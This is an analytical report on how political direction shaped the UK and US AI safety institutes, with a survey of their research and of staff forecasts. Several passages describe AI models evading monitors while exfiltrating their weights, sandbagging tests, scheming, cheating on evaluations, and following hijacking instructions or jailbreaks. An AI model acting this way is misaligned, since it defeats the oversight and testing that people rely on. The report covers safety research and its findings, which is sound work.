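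Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) named the Treasury, the offices of Cairncross and Kratsios, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. It did not name NIST. In its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the group asked the court to order the agencies to process its requests quickly.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but Cairncross's office later wrote to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The dispute concerns the rules for testing, so it cannot show whether the government is hiding an alarming result. But it makes the secrecy harder to defend as a protection against hackers, because a list of participating companies would reveal little about how to attack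 a computer system. A contract might contain commercial secrets, though. Without the rules, outsiders also cannot tell which results the agencies must withhold and which they choose to withhold.

### White House direction and the CAISSI name

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Information reported the plan, citing a White House official, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised it. The official said that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report with the White House or Commerce.

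A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before the move. If so, the White House already shared control in June, when Cairncross and others halted publication, and perhaps in April, when Burns lost the job. The October plan would then have made an informal arrangement more formal.

The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for current staff. The AP did not name the office or mention the three transfers in the October plan, so it is unclear how much of that plan had gone ahead. The centre remained part of Commerce.

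Critics feared that the new arrangement might allow the White House to change or suppress findings to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, said she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" making policy on such powerful technology. The report gave no example of the White House altering a result.

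Others thought closer ties could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money, both of which it lacked. Officials who work beside Kratsios and Cairncross can tell them about a dangerous test result in person. Researchers might therefore have more effect on policy but lose the chance to inform the public. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the White House responds to unwelcome findings, which outsiders cannot observe while the findings stay private.

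The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. It said Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and had asked his science advisory council for a report on risks. In October Trump had also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal work on AI. The public may therefore hear the government's views on AI risk mainly from presidential advisers, even if CAISSI's researchers supply some of the evidence.

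On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and by 12 October the centre had been renamed CAISSI as a result. The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while many researchers use it for future systems that far exceed human abilities, including those they fear people could not control. CAISSI's staff may therefore find it harder to distinguish findings about current models from forecasts about much more powerful ones, and readers could confuse the two.

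### Britain

Adam Beaumont, formerly of GCHQ, became interim director of UK AISI in September 2025, the main British change in this period. The institute confirmed the appointment only after a journalist asked about it, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont replaced Oliver Ilott, the founding director, who had been promoted to a more senior AI post in DSIT. Nothing in the article suggests that ministers were unhappy with Ilott.

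Transformer said the choice would reinforce the institute's focus on national security and probably strengthen its links with the intelligence agencies. Beaumont had worked in government since 2007, and the institute said his career included leading an AI research laboratory. An intelligence background could make a director more inclined to withhold findings, since GCHQ works largely in secret. It could also help staff get the sensitive knowledge they need for cyber tests. Beaumont said the institute should admit uncertainty about the future of AI, "resist false certainty" and build evidence for government. A researcher could take that as support for careful forecasts or as a warning against alarming ones.

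The appointment came soon after Liz Kendall replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary in a reshuffle, but Beaumont was a career official who kept the institute running through the change of ministers, as British civil servants normally do.

Transformer's account contained no allegation that anyone had suppressed UK AISI's findings. Neither did the public complaints about the institute from the Ada Lovelace Institute, Full Fact and the MP Liam Byrne, which concerned bias research and a delayed meeting. This is weak evidence that suppression has not happened, because neither Transformer nor the complainants were investigating it. The American halt became public when unnamed people described it to the Wall Street Journal, and a British official who did the same would breach the Civil Service Code.

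The absence of allegations is stronger evidence against a general publication ban than against small changes. If ministers had told UK AISI to stop publishing, outsiders would have noticed within a few months, and the institute was still releasing alarming test results in September 2026. But there would be no gap in the publication record if a manager removed one forecast from a draft or delayed a paper until interest in it had passed.

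## What the institutes published before and after the changes

UK AISI kept publishing research on loss of control after ministers removed "safety" from its name, but its research plans no longer included bias. CAISI kept publishing test results, nearly all of them about Chinese models. It had stopped reporting on Chinese state propaganda before June 2026, when officials told it to pause its public reports.

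### A word count

Counting words gives a rough measure of how the institutes' language changed. The British comparison uses the UK government's founding paper of November 2023 and the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025. The count covers the whole text of each except the names of organisations, summits and publications. It includes "biased" under "bias" and "societal" under "society", and excludes "cybersecurity" and "civil society". Rates per thousand words are in brackets.

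| Term | Founding paper, 2023 (about 4,800 words) | Research agenda, 2025 (about 8,600 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 40 (8.3) | 36 (4.2) |
| Security | 12 (2.5) | 21 (2.4) |
| Loss of control | 2 (0.4) | 3 (0.3) |
| Bias | 7 (1.5) | 0 (0) |
| Society | 11 (2.3) | 12 (1.4) |

"Safety" was half as common in the agenda as in the founding paper, and 16 of its 36 uses in the agenda were in the technical term "safety case". It still appeared more often than "security", which was no more frequent than before, although ministers had put "security" in the institute's name three months earlier. Bias disappeared, as ministers had said it would. Some of these differences would probably have arisen anyway, because the founding paper explained a new institute to Parliament and the agenda described technical projects to other researchers.

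The figures for "loss of control" are misleading. Both documents rarely use the phrase, but about a third of the agenda is about the subject, in sections on autonomous systems, control and alignment. The founding paper has little more than a paragraph on it.

The American texts are too short for reliable rates. The earlier one is the headline, subheadings and first sentence (103 words) of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, from May 2024. The later one is the mission statement (about 240 words) on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, as it stood in November 2026. "Safety" fell from three uses (29 per thousand words) to none, and "security" rose from none to three (12 per thousand). The other terms appear in neither text. A press release about a vision for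 AI safety was bound to use the word "safety", so the counts show the direction of the change but not its size.

### Why a change of words need not be a change of work

In June 2025 NIST described CAISI as industry's main contact in government for "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". The CAISSI page uses the same phrase with "SI" in place of "AI". This change of term does not necessarily mean that anyone's job changed.

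The AI Security Institute also broadened its use of "security" to cover work it had previously called safety. In its founding paper, AI security meant protecting AI systems from people who might disrupt, damage or steal them, and AI safety meant preventing harm of any kind from AI. By those definitions, a model that escapes human control is a safety problem. But in a job advert online in May 2025, the institute listed loss of control among "risks with security implications", alongside weapons, cyber attacks and fraud.

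Other adverts show a similar continuity. In January 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised for a "Loss of Control Evaluations Lead" to study abilities that could lead to "extreme harms", starting with AI systems that copy or improve themselves. In November 2026 AISI invited applications to a "Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team", which tests how well models can hack, act independently and do AI research. The team measures much the same abilities, but the newer advert mentions "serious harm" and not loss of control, so applicants learn less about how bad the institute thinks the outcome could be.

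UK AISI's mission statement also became less dramatic. According to the AI Safety Institute's *About us* page, it existed to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. On the AI Security Institute's *About us* page, the aim is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks. The new wording drops the earlier implication that progress might outrun expectations.

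Some of the wording reveals political direction. The research agenda contains ten lists of future projects, and above each the institute wrote that it might add topics after consulting experts and "informed by government priorities". CAISI was more explicit. On a recruitment page that was online in December 2025, it sought experts to help it "deliver on America's AI Action Plan". According to NIST (2026), CAISI's chief of staff presented its five aims in March 2026: to spread the use of AI in the United States, encourage the use of American AI abroad, track competition with China, support secure deployment and protect American AI from adversaries. None of them mentions the risk that AI could escape human control.

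Researchers may also change what they work on without being told to. On its *Careers* page, the AI Security Institute asks for pragmatists who "track what moves decisions and drop work that doesn't". This approach is sensible for an institute that wants to be useful to government, but staff who followed it would drop a subject if ministers ignored it for long enough.

### Loss of control and alignment at UK AISI

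The 2025 agenda describes three connected lines of research. The Autonomous Systems team studies whether models could escape oversight. It breaks a dangerous ability, such as a model copying itself across the internet, into smaller skills and builds a test for each one, often with mock websites and networks. In one of its 50 self-replication tasks, a model had to smuggle out the numerical weights that make up an AI system while doing a legitimate job, without another model noticing.

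The team also planned to study "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly in a test to hide its abilities. A model might do this if it detected that it was being tested. Sandbagging would undermine most of the institute's other results, which depend on models performing as well as they can.

The Control team asks whether people could safely use a model that was trying to cause harm. Its researchers build copies of the systems that AI companies use, set up monitoring and restrictions, and have a "red team" play the part of the hostile model. In one sketch of a safety case, the team set out three things a company would have to show before it could trust its controls to stop an AI agent leaking data:

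1. The red team brought out the model's full ability to steal data.
2. The controls work at least as well in real use as they did in the test.
3. The company made cautious assumptions when it estimated the probability of a leak from the test results.

The Alignment team wants to prevent AI systems from even attempting harm. It started with honesty, because an honest system could help with other safety research without secretly sabotaging it. The team looks for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, proofs that a system will have a certain property if its training has run to completion. It combines these proofs with experiments that check whether training reaches that point. One method it studies is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can assess answers too complex to check directly.

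The institute wrote that there were "no known reliable methods" for stopping sufficiently capable AI systems from getting round safeguards and causing harm, and that ways of overseeing such systems were likely to be unreliable. It said the alignment work was meant to remain effective as systems passed human-level AI and approached superintelligence. The institute published this about three months after Peter Kyle had dismissed "doomsayers" in Munich, so civil servants could still approve a grave forecast written in technical language.

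Later publications continued this work. The Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, and new partners brought its total funding to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI). Grants may widen what people can say, since taking government money does not make a university researcher a civil servant. In April AISI published an update on how it tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and the post's title included the words "AI safety".

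The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compiled its test results for a general audience. Two models succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests. The institute said that no model had tried to copy itself spontaneously and that a real attempt would probably fail. In December 2026 it reported that the most advanced models were becoming harder to oversee.

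The institute was still publishing such work almost two years after the renaming, which is strong evidence that its research on loss of control continued. It is weaker evidence about how freely staff could describe the danger, because a department can soften a paper before clearing it.

### What became of the work on social harms

UK AISI kept part of its original work on social harms. By 2025 a Human Influence team was studying manipulation, including emotional attachment to chatbots and influence too subtle for users to notice. The published plans omitted bias, discrimination and privacy, which were all subjects in the founding paper.

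A team on "Societal Resilience" was new in 2025. It planned to track how people and businesses used AI and to look for large-scale risks, such as:

- excessive reliance on AI
- unstable markets caused by interacting AI agents
- harm to health from unreliable answers
- disruption to jobs

These are social harms, and some are politically awkward for a government that promotes AI. The institute also wrote that the spread of AI was likely to cause "significant disruption" to social institutions. Ministers therefore seem to have excluded bias in particular, but not the effects of AI on society in general.

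The boundary was not completely rigid. In one study, people and chatbots played a game in which one player questioned another and tried to work out whether the answers were true. The researchers hoped to learn whether AI could deceive some groups of people more easily than others. Such a result would be close to a finding about unequal treatment, but the institute presented the study as work on manipulation. In April 2026 the institute also published a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. It found that how users phrased their messages affected how sycophantic the models were.

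### Disagreement over AI scheming

Staff at UK AISI have also published doubts about evidence of alarming AI behaviour. In 2025 Chris Summerfield, who had joined the institute to lead its work on societal impacts, published *Lessons from a Chimp* with colleagues. They compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with experiments in the 1970s that tried to teach apes language. The ape researchers had read human traits into the animals' behaviour, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory. Summerfield and his colleagues thought research on scheming risked the same mistakes, and recommended ways to make it more rigorous.

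The paper is good evidence that the institute had no single approved view, because the institute's own research agenda, published only weeks earlier, included plans to test whether models could scheme without revealing it in their written reasoning. But ministers wanted the public to trust AI, so scepticism about such risks was politically easier to publish than alarm. The reports on sabotage and oversight that the institute later published are therefore a better test of its freedom.

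### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

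- The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- AI agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.
- That DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common "jailbreak", a technique for getting round safeguards. The American models answered 8%.
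- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The announcement mixed these findings with politics. Lutnick said in it that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The results support a warning about DeepSeek's security, but they cover only three models from one company and cannot show that all foreign AI is dangerous. The headline claim that DeepSeek cost more to use was also rather selective, because it relied on a single American model that was 35% cheaper on average for similar performance.

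The next DeepSeek evaluation was more restrained. CAISI (2026) published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May without quoting a politician, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months.

CAISI calculated the gap with a method borrowed from school testing, called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

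p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from the test results, then looked for the date when American models had reached DeepSeek's level. On its scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which means GPT-5.5 has more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a typical task.

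The result depends on which tasks the testers include. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private software test that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes deliberate selection less likely. However, outsiders cannot repeat the private test.

UK AISI's work provides some support, having found a gap of four to seven months between open and closed models on cyber tasks. CAISI's own figures for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, imply a gap of about four months.

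CAISI also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. This finding did not suit the administration's message, which is some evidence that political appointees were not approving only comparisons favorable to American models.

### The missing tests for Chinese state narratives

American officials were testing Chinese models for propaganda before CAISI was told to do so in the AI Action Plan. In July 2025 the State and Commerce Departments were asking the models standard questions in Chinese and English, according to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). A State Department official said the government might publish the results.

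CAISI published such results twice in 2025, first in the September report on DeepSeek and then in a 12 December report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers asked Kimi K2 Thinking about subjects on which the party has known talking points, and measured what share of those points each answer agreed with. According to CAISI, the model agreed with about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so the scores in the two reports are not comparable.

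A company choosing a model would miss most of the problem if it tested Kimi only in English. CAISI also put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-5 as a baseline, though the comparison covered only agreement with one government's views.

The next two evaluations did not include these tests. The May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered abilities, safeguards and resistance to attack, and it lists no benchmarks on censorship. The documents therefore support Khanna's (2026) complaint that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda in Chinese models.

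The order to pause public reports cannot have caused the first omission, since officials reportedly gave it in June, after the DeepSeek evaluation came out on 1 May. CAISI's staff may have lacked time, because they tested the model in April and published almost immediately. Officials may have decided the subject was no longer worth reporting on, or the centre may have run the tests and kept the results private. CAISI did not explain the omission in either report.

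### Kimi K3 and other assessments after the June order

CAISI published at least two model assessments within seven weeks of the press reports about the order. The first, of GLM-5.2, appeared on 17 July. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber attacks. The model also blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models did. Some results were favourable. For example, no publicly known attack hijacked the model.

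On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a week after Moonshot AI released it. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in software that the Chrome browser relies on, and measures how far a model gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

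The testers also told Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempt. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models tested earlier had succeeded in six and seven.

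*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) disclosed its limits. The simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark, so it was more uncertain than other models' scores. The testers concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

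These publications make it harder to say what the June order prohibited. It cannot have worked as a complete ban on cyber results, or even on results for American models, because the GLM-5.2 report gives Anthropic's Mythos Preview a score of 57% on ExploitBench, although officials had reportedly been worried about what people could do with Mythos. The report includes that score only for comparison with GLM-5.2, a Chinese competitor.

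CAISI also assessed Chinese models at least as often after the order as before it. It published three assessments in the seven months from the end of September 2025 to the start of May 2026. After the order it released assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and NIST's list of CAISI's publications also has an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The list has no separate evaluation of an American model since the institute became CAISI, though an earlier entry describes joint testing with UK AISI before a model's release.

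The order may therefore have blocked reports of a kind the public had not yet received. CAISI had published only a fraction of the 40 or more evaluations it had completed by May. Many of the others probably involved models that companies had supplied in confidence, which would be reason enough to withhold them. The pattern also fits a political preference for publishing the weaknesses of Chinese models. The list of publications is not enough to decide between these explanations, because it does not show which reports CAISI wanted to release.

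### Findings, forecasts and recommendations

Most of what both institutes publish consists of findings. They differ more in their forecasts.

| Kind of statement | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Two models passed more than 60% of self-replication tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind leading American models |
| Forecast | Ways of overseeing highly capable AI are likely to be unreliable | Flaws in DeepSeek's models may put users and national security at risk |
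| Recommendation | Technical practices that AI developers most urgently need | Draft practices for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks |

UK AISI's forecasts extend to AI systems much more capable than today's. CAISI's model assessments focus on existing models and their users, in line with Lutnick's instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". But CAISI has studied some behaviour relevant to loss of control. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* refers to a December 2025 article on how AI models cheat in tests, which is based partly on CAISI's own experience. CAISI treated this as a measurement problem, although a model that cheats in a test is also not doing what its testers intended.

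Both institutes' recommendations are mostly technical advice to developers and other testers. In the research agenda and the model assessments, neither institute calls for a pause in AI development or a new law, or estimates the probability of a global catastrophe. Civil service rules could explain why the UK institute makes no policy demands, but they do not prohibit it from estimating a probability. The researchers may have thought the evidence was too weak to support an estimate, or expected a reviewer to remove one.

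Drafts and clearance decisions would help settle the question, but neither institute routinely publishes them. Even the clearance files would not include a forecast that a researcher deleted before anyone else read it. UK AISI acknowledged in its agenda that it could not reveal all its methods and aims because the work was sensitive, and it left out details of its biology and chemistry research.

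## What staff said before, during and after government service

In March 2026 Geoffrey Irving, then UK AISI's chief scientist, declined to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe because he was a civil servant. By the end of June he had left. He told an interviewer that superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years and that the world should already be slowing down.

Outsiders have few ways to look for limits on what staff can say, and one is to compare their statements in office with their statements afterwards. Irving is the clearest case. Other staff made fewer comparable statements or still work at the institutes, but their careers help to explain why his public statements changed.

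### Geoffrey Irving in office

Irving worried about advanced AI years before he joined the government. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he recalled disagreeing at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it became more powerful. Irving thought its behaviour could change once it passed human ability, because none of its training data would come from that stage. He later led a team at Google DeepMind, left in December 2023 to join UK AISI, and started work in April 2024.

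Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI*, published on the institute's website in 2024, that progress on safety was too slow compared with progress in AI. He thought many safety methods could work eventually, "but we do need that sufficient time". He said market forces pushed companies towards speed, and he wanted governments to help them coordinate on safer choices. He gave no date for advanced AI and no probability of disaster, and he did not call for a pause.

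He was similarly careful when he spoke to the TIME journalist Perrigo that year. He described alignment, the task of making AI do what people want, as solvable. On regulation, he said only that there "may be future developments", though he thought it appropriate to press companies to cooperate with the government. In autumn 2025, Irving (2025) shared online a new UK AISI report on whether progress towards human-level AI would be fast or slow. Staff could therefore discuss timing in public, at least as a range of possibilities.

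Geoffrey Irving gave a long interview to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, published on 1 March 2026 as *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. He said that current safety methods would not provide many "nines" of reliability (99.9% has three). AI companies planned to rely on practical safeguards until AI could automate safety research, and he warned that these might all fail for the same reason. He also criticised the world's response to the deceptive behaviour models had shown in 2025. Developers had worked on defences but had mostly carried on training stronger models.

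The host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether all this implied at least a 10% chance of doom. Irving declined to answer, saying he did not give numbers "as a civil servant". He said yes when Labenz asked whether he took the possibility of catastrophe seriously. He would not discuss exact timelines either, but said he and the institute gave significant probability to rapid progress.

Irving declined to answer several other questions for what seem to be different reasons. He would not say much about China or American politics, which are diplomatically sensitive, or about UK AISI's access to models, which it was still negotiating with companies. He kept some of the institute's work on loss of control private. He also declined to take sides in a technical dispute about whether developers should use interpretability tools during training. If outsiders counted every refusal as evidence of political control,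 they would greatly overstate how much there was.

### His departure and the call to slow down

In May, Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI*, a post on his own website, that he would soon leave. He was leaving because his family was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He called UK AISI his "favourite job to date" and planned to remain an adviser. The post contains no timeline or probability. He wrote that governments had a critical role in how companies develop and deploy AI, a view ministers would have had little reason to dispute.

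Irving was much more specific when he spoke to 80,000 Hours on 29 June (Reed, 2026). The host, Reed, had also worked at UK AISI. Reed summarised Irving's forecast as superintelligence in two to three years. Irving accepted this, but said it could take 10 or even 20 years and that he hoped it would. He described the companies' safety plans as "very dicey". Asked when to slow down, he replied "Now", and added that a careful analysis would probably put the right moment in the past.

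He described three levels of government action:

1. Any government can strengthen its own defences against biological and cyber attacks.
2. Governments can press companies to pause for at least a few months before training a very dangerous model. Companies would move people and computing power to safety work, and could afford to use safer training methods that were two to ten times slower.
3. Several countries can agree a longer slowdown by treaty, with technical monitoring, human audits and inspections.

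Irving wanted governments to attempt all three. He accepted that a treaty would affect companies unequally and that stopping new training would have an economic cost, but he thought the cost would be bearable because businesses had barely begun to use existing models. Slowing down might need the agreement of fewer than ten people, mainly company bosses and national leaders.

| | In office, 2024 | In office, March 2026 | Leaving post, May 2026 | After leaving, June 2026 |
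|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | No number | Declined to give a number, but took the risk seriously | No number | Described the companies' plans as "very dicey" |
| Timing | Safety research too slow for the pace of AI | Significant probability of rapid progress; no dates | No dates | Superintelligence most likely in two to three years |
| Policy | Governments should help companies coordinate | Governments need shared information in case they decide to act | Governments have a critical role | Slow down now; try for pauses and a treaty |

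His recommendations changed most. In 2024 he had already told the public that safety research needed more time and that governments should help provide it, so recommending a slowdown followed naturally from what he had written. But he had not said how much time was needed or what governments should do. His forecasts changed too. He first described rapid progress as one serious possibility, and later gave a likely date. His assessment of the technical evidence hardly changed. In both interviews he thought the companies' plans might work but that nobody had good grounds for confidence in them.

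### David Krueger

In 2023, as a Cambridge professor, David Krueger initiated a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and the heads of the main AI companies signed it. He then joined the founding team of UK AISI and left in early 2024, after about six months.

He explained why to Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, which combines interviews from April and June 2026. One main reason was that he "was not able to continue doing this kind of public outreach". The other was that he thought the institute's work was inadequate, because it concentrated on technical research and safety tests, which he considered too immature to rely on and likely to give false assurance.

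Krueger's is the most direct complaint about speech from someone who left either institute, but it is quite general. He did not describe a talk that a manager refused to approve or say which rule stopped him. He may have run into the ordinary requirement for clearance, or realised that campaigning was incompatible with being a civil servant. He left under Rishi Sunak's government, a year before ministers took "safety" out of the institute's name, so the 2025 changes cannot have caused the restriction he described.

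By 2026 Krueger was running Evitable, which campaigns to end the race to superintelligence. He thought human extinction "more likely than not" if governments did not change course, and expected superhuman AI within about four years. His simplest proposal was to get rid of the largest AI data centres, the newest chips and the means of making them. Henri Mattila, a sceptic of both doomsday forecasts and government intervention, objected, as much on grounds of political values as of science, that enforcing such limits would give states extraordinary power over information and private business.

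Krueger's forecast seems to have changed less than his proposals. He recalled that when he learned about deep learning, the method behind modern AI, in 2012, he began to think superintelligence might be a couple of decades away, which would mean the early 2030s. His 2026 forecast implies superhuman AI by about 2030. He may misremember what he thought 14 years earlier, but his account does not suggest that leaving government changed his view of the timing.

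### People who spoke out before they were appointed

Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, had also taken a strong public position. In April 2023 he published an essay in the Financial Times called "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent system that could develop without supervision and transform the world around it. Two months later Sunak's government chose him to lead the taskforce that became the institute.

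When Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the institute's founders, left the civil service in August 2024, Hogarth, as chair, praised what a technical expert could achieve in public service, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*. A tribute to a colleague is milder than an essay about the future of humanity, so the difference in tone is not evidence that Hogarth had changed his mind or that anyone had told him to be quiet.

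Paul Christiano came to the American institute with some of the most detailed public forecasts of any official at either body. *Graphical Representations* is one of several attempts to explain the estimates he published in 2023. According to *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. The second figure has three parts:

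- AI takeover: 22%
- most people dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war: 9%
- other lasting damage, such as a permanent dystopia: 15%

Christiano thought most people would die in only half of the takeover cases, and he put the total chance of most people dying, from takeover or other causes, at 20%. His 46% figure is therefore not an estimate of extinction.

Staff and scientists at NIST threatened to resign over his expected appointment in 2024, according to at least two anonymous sources who spoke to VentureBeat. The headline identified him as an effective altruist, part of a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI, so his colleagues may have objected more to his associations than to his forecasts. Commerce appointed him anyway. The episode still suggests that a researcher who publishes forecasts could face opposition when seeking government work years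 later, from other scientists as well as politicians.

If Christiano has not repeated or revised his estimates in public since joining, that would be weak evidence that someone stopped him. Commerce's rules would let him publish them as personal views, but he may have preferred not to publish a number that journalists would attribute to the US government, or that would annoy the companies giving the centre access to their models. He may also give forecasts to officials in private.

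### What leavers say about the work

Irving's account of working under government rules is mostly favourable. He wrote in May that friction had in many ways decreased during his time at UK AISI, and that people who used their freedom to get results tended to be given more. In June he recalled that the institute had at first been slightly less bureaucratic than DeepMind. It became more bureaucratic as it grew, but staff kept trying to simplify its procedures. He continued to publish research as chief scientist. He does not describe in his leaving post how the department cleared any particular paper.

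He was also frank about politics while still in office, saying in March that UK AISI was "beholden to politicians" and adjusted its work to ministers' priorities. He said both the Conservative and Labour governments had supported it well, so staff could work on what they considered important. An official could hardly have said in public that ministers were obstructing the institute. However, he still spoke warmly of it in June, just after calling for a policy that no British minister had adopted. He also urged safety researchers at AI companies to join governments, which he would have been unlikely to do if he thought the government had silenced its scientists.

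In his leaving post, Irving wrote that the range of useful actions open to the institute had seemed to shrink after 2024, then had recently "expanded enormously". He did not say what caused either change. The earlier decline could have been related to the institute's 2025 renaming, or to changes in technology, budgets or foreign governments.

Other departing staff said less. Rajkumar called his two years in the civil service "an honour and a privilege". Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, had negotiated its agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In her farewell post of February 2025, which Fortune (2025) quoted, she looked forward to her former staff's work "to advance the science of AI safety". NIST removed the term "AI safety" from its agreement with research partners the following month. She did not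 say in the post whether anyone had limited what she could publish.

Christina Knight, who also worked at the American institute, recalled on a Lawfare podcast that staff had "very specific government language" for explaining what an AI safety institute was. It described an institute as a scientific office that isn't necessarily a regulator. Agreed definitions like this are common in government. They can shape how staff speak, but this one would not stop anyone from publishing a worrying result.

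Farewell messages are usually polite, and people who hope to work with their old colleagues have reason to be generous. Irving's post also encouraged experienced researchers to apply for his job. Krueger had less reason to be kind, since he thought the institute was doing the wrong work. Even so, his complaint and Irving's praise are compatible, because a scientist who mainly wants to do research and advise officials may feel quite free in the civil service, even if one who mainly wants to persuade the public may find it intolerable.

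The two men also disagree about how to be useful. Irving argued that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. When UK AISI presented its own findings together with those of independent testers such as METR and Apollo, foreign officials paid more attention than they would have to the testers alone. Krueger gave up that access because he thought public pressure was necessary and technical testing was not enough. If Irving is right, a researcher who leaves can speak more freely but no longer reaches some of the people most able to act.

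### Explaining the change

Speech rules best explain why Irving refused to give a probability in March, because he gave his job as the reason. They probably also explain why he did not call for a slowdown while in office. But the rules do not clearly prohibit forecasts, and Irving did not say whether a manager had told him to avoid numbers or he had decided to himself. He may have been censoring himself, or he may just have been sensibly cautious, since a headline could present his personal guess as the British government's estimate.

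Irving's beliefs may also have changed, but his main arguments were much the same in March and June, and Reed introduced the two-to-three-year forecast as something Irving had said before. In June Irving thought the right time to slow down had already passed, which implies that the case for slowing down existed while he was in office, but he could have reached that conclusion only after leaving.

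The technology was also changing quickly. Irving said in March that AI agents had become good enough for his hobby, computer-checked mathematics, in just the previous few weeks. In June he gave the speed of recent progress as one reason to expect superintelligence soon. Someone who stayed at UK AISI could have privately shortened their forecast for the same reason. New evidence might explain why Irving's estimate was so short, but it doesn't explain why he was willing to discuss dates in June and not in March.

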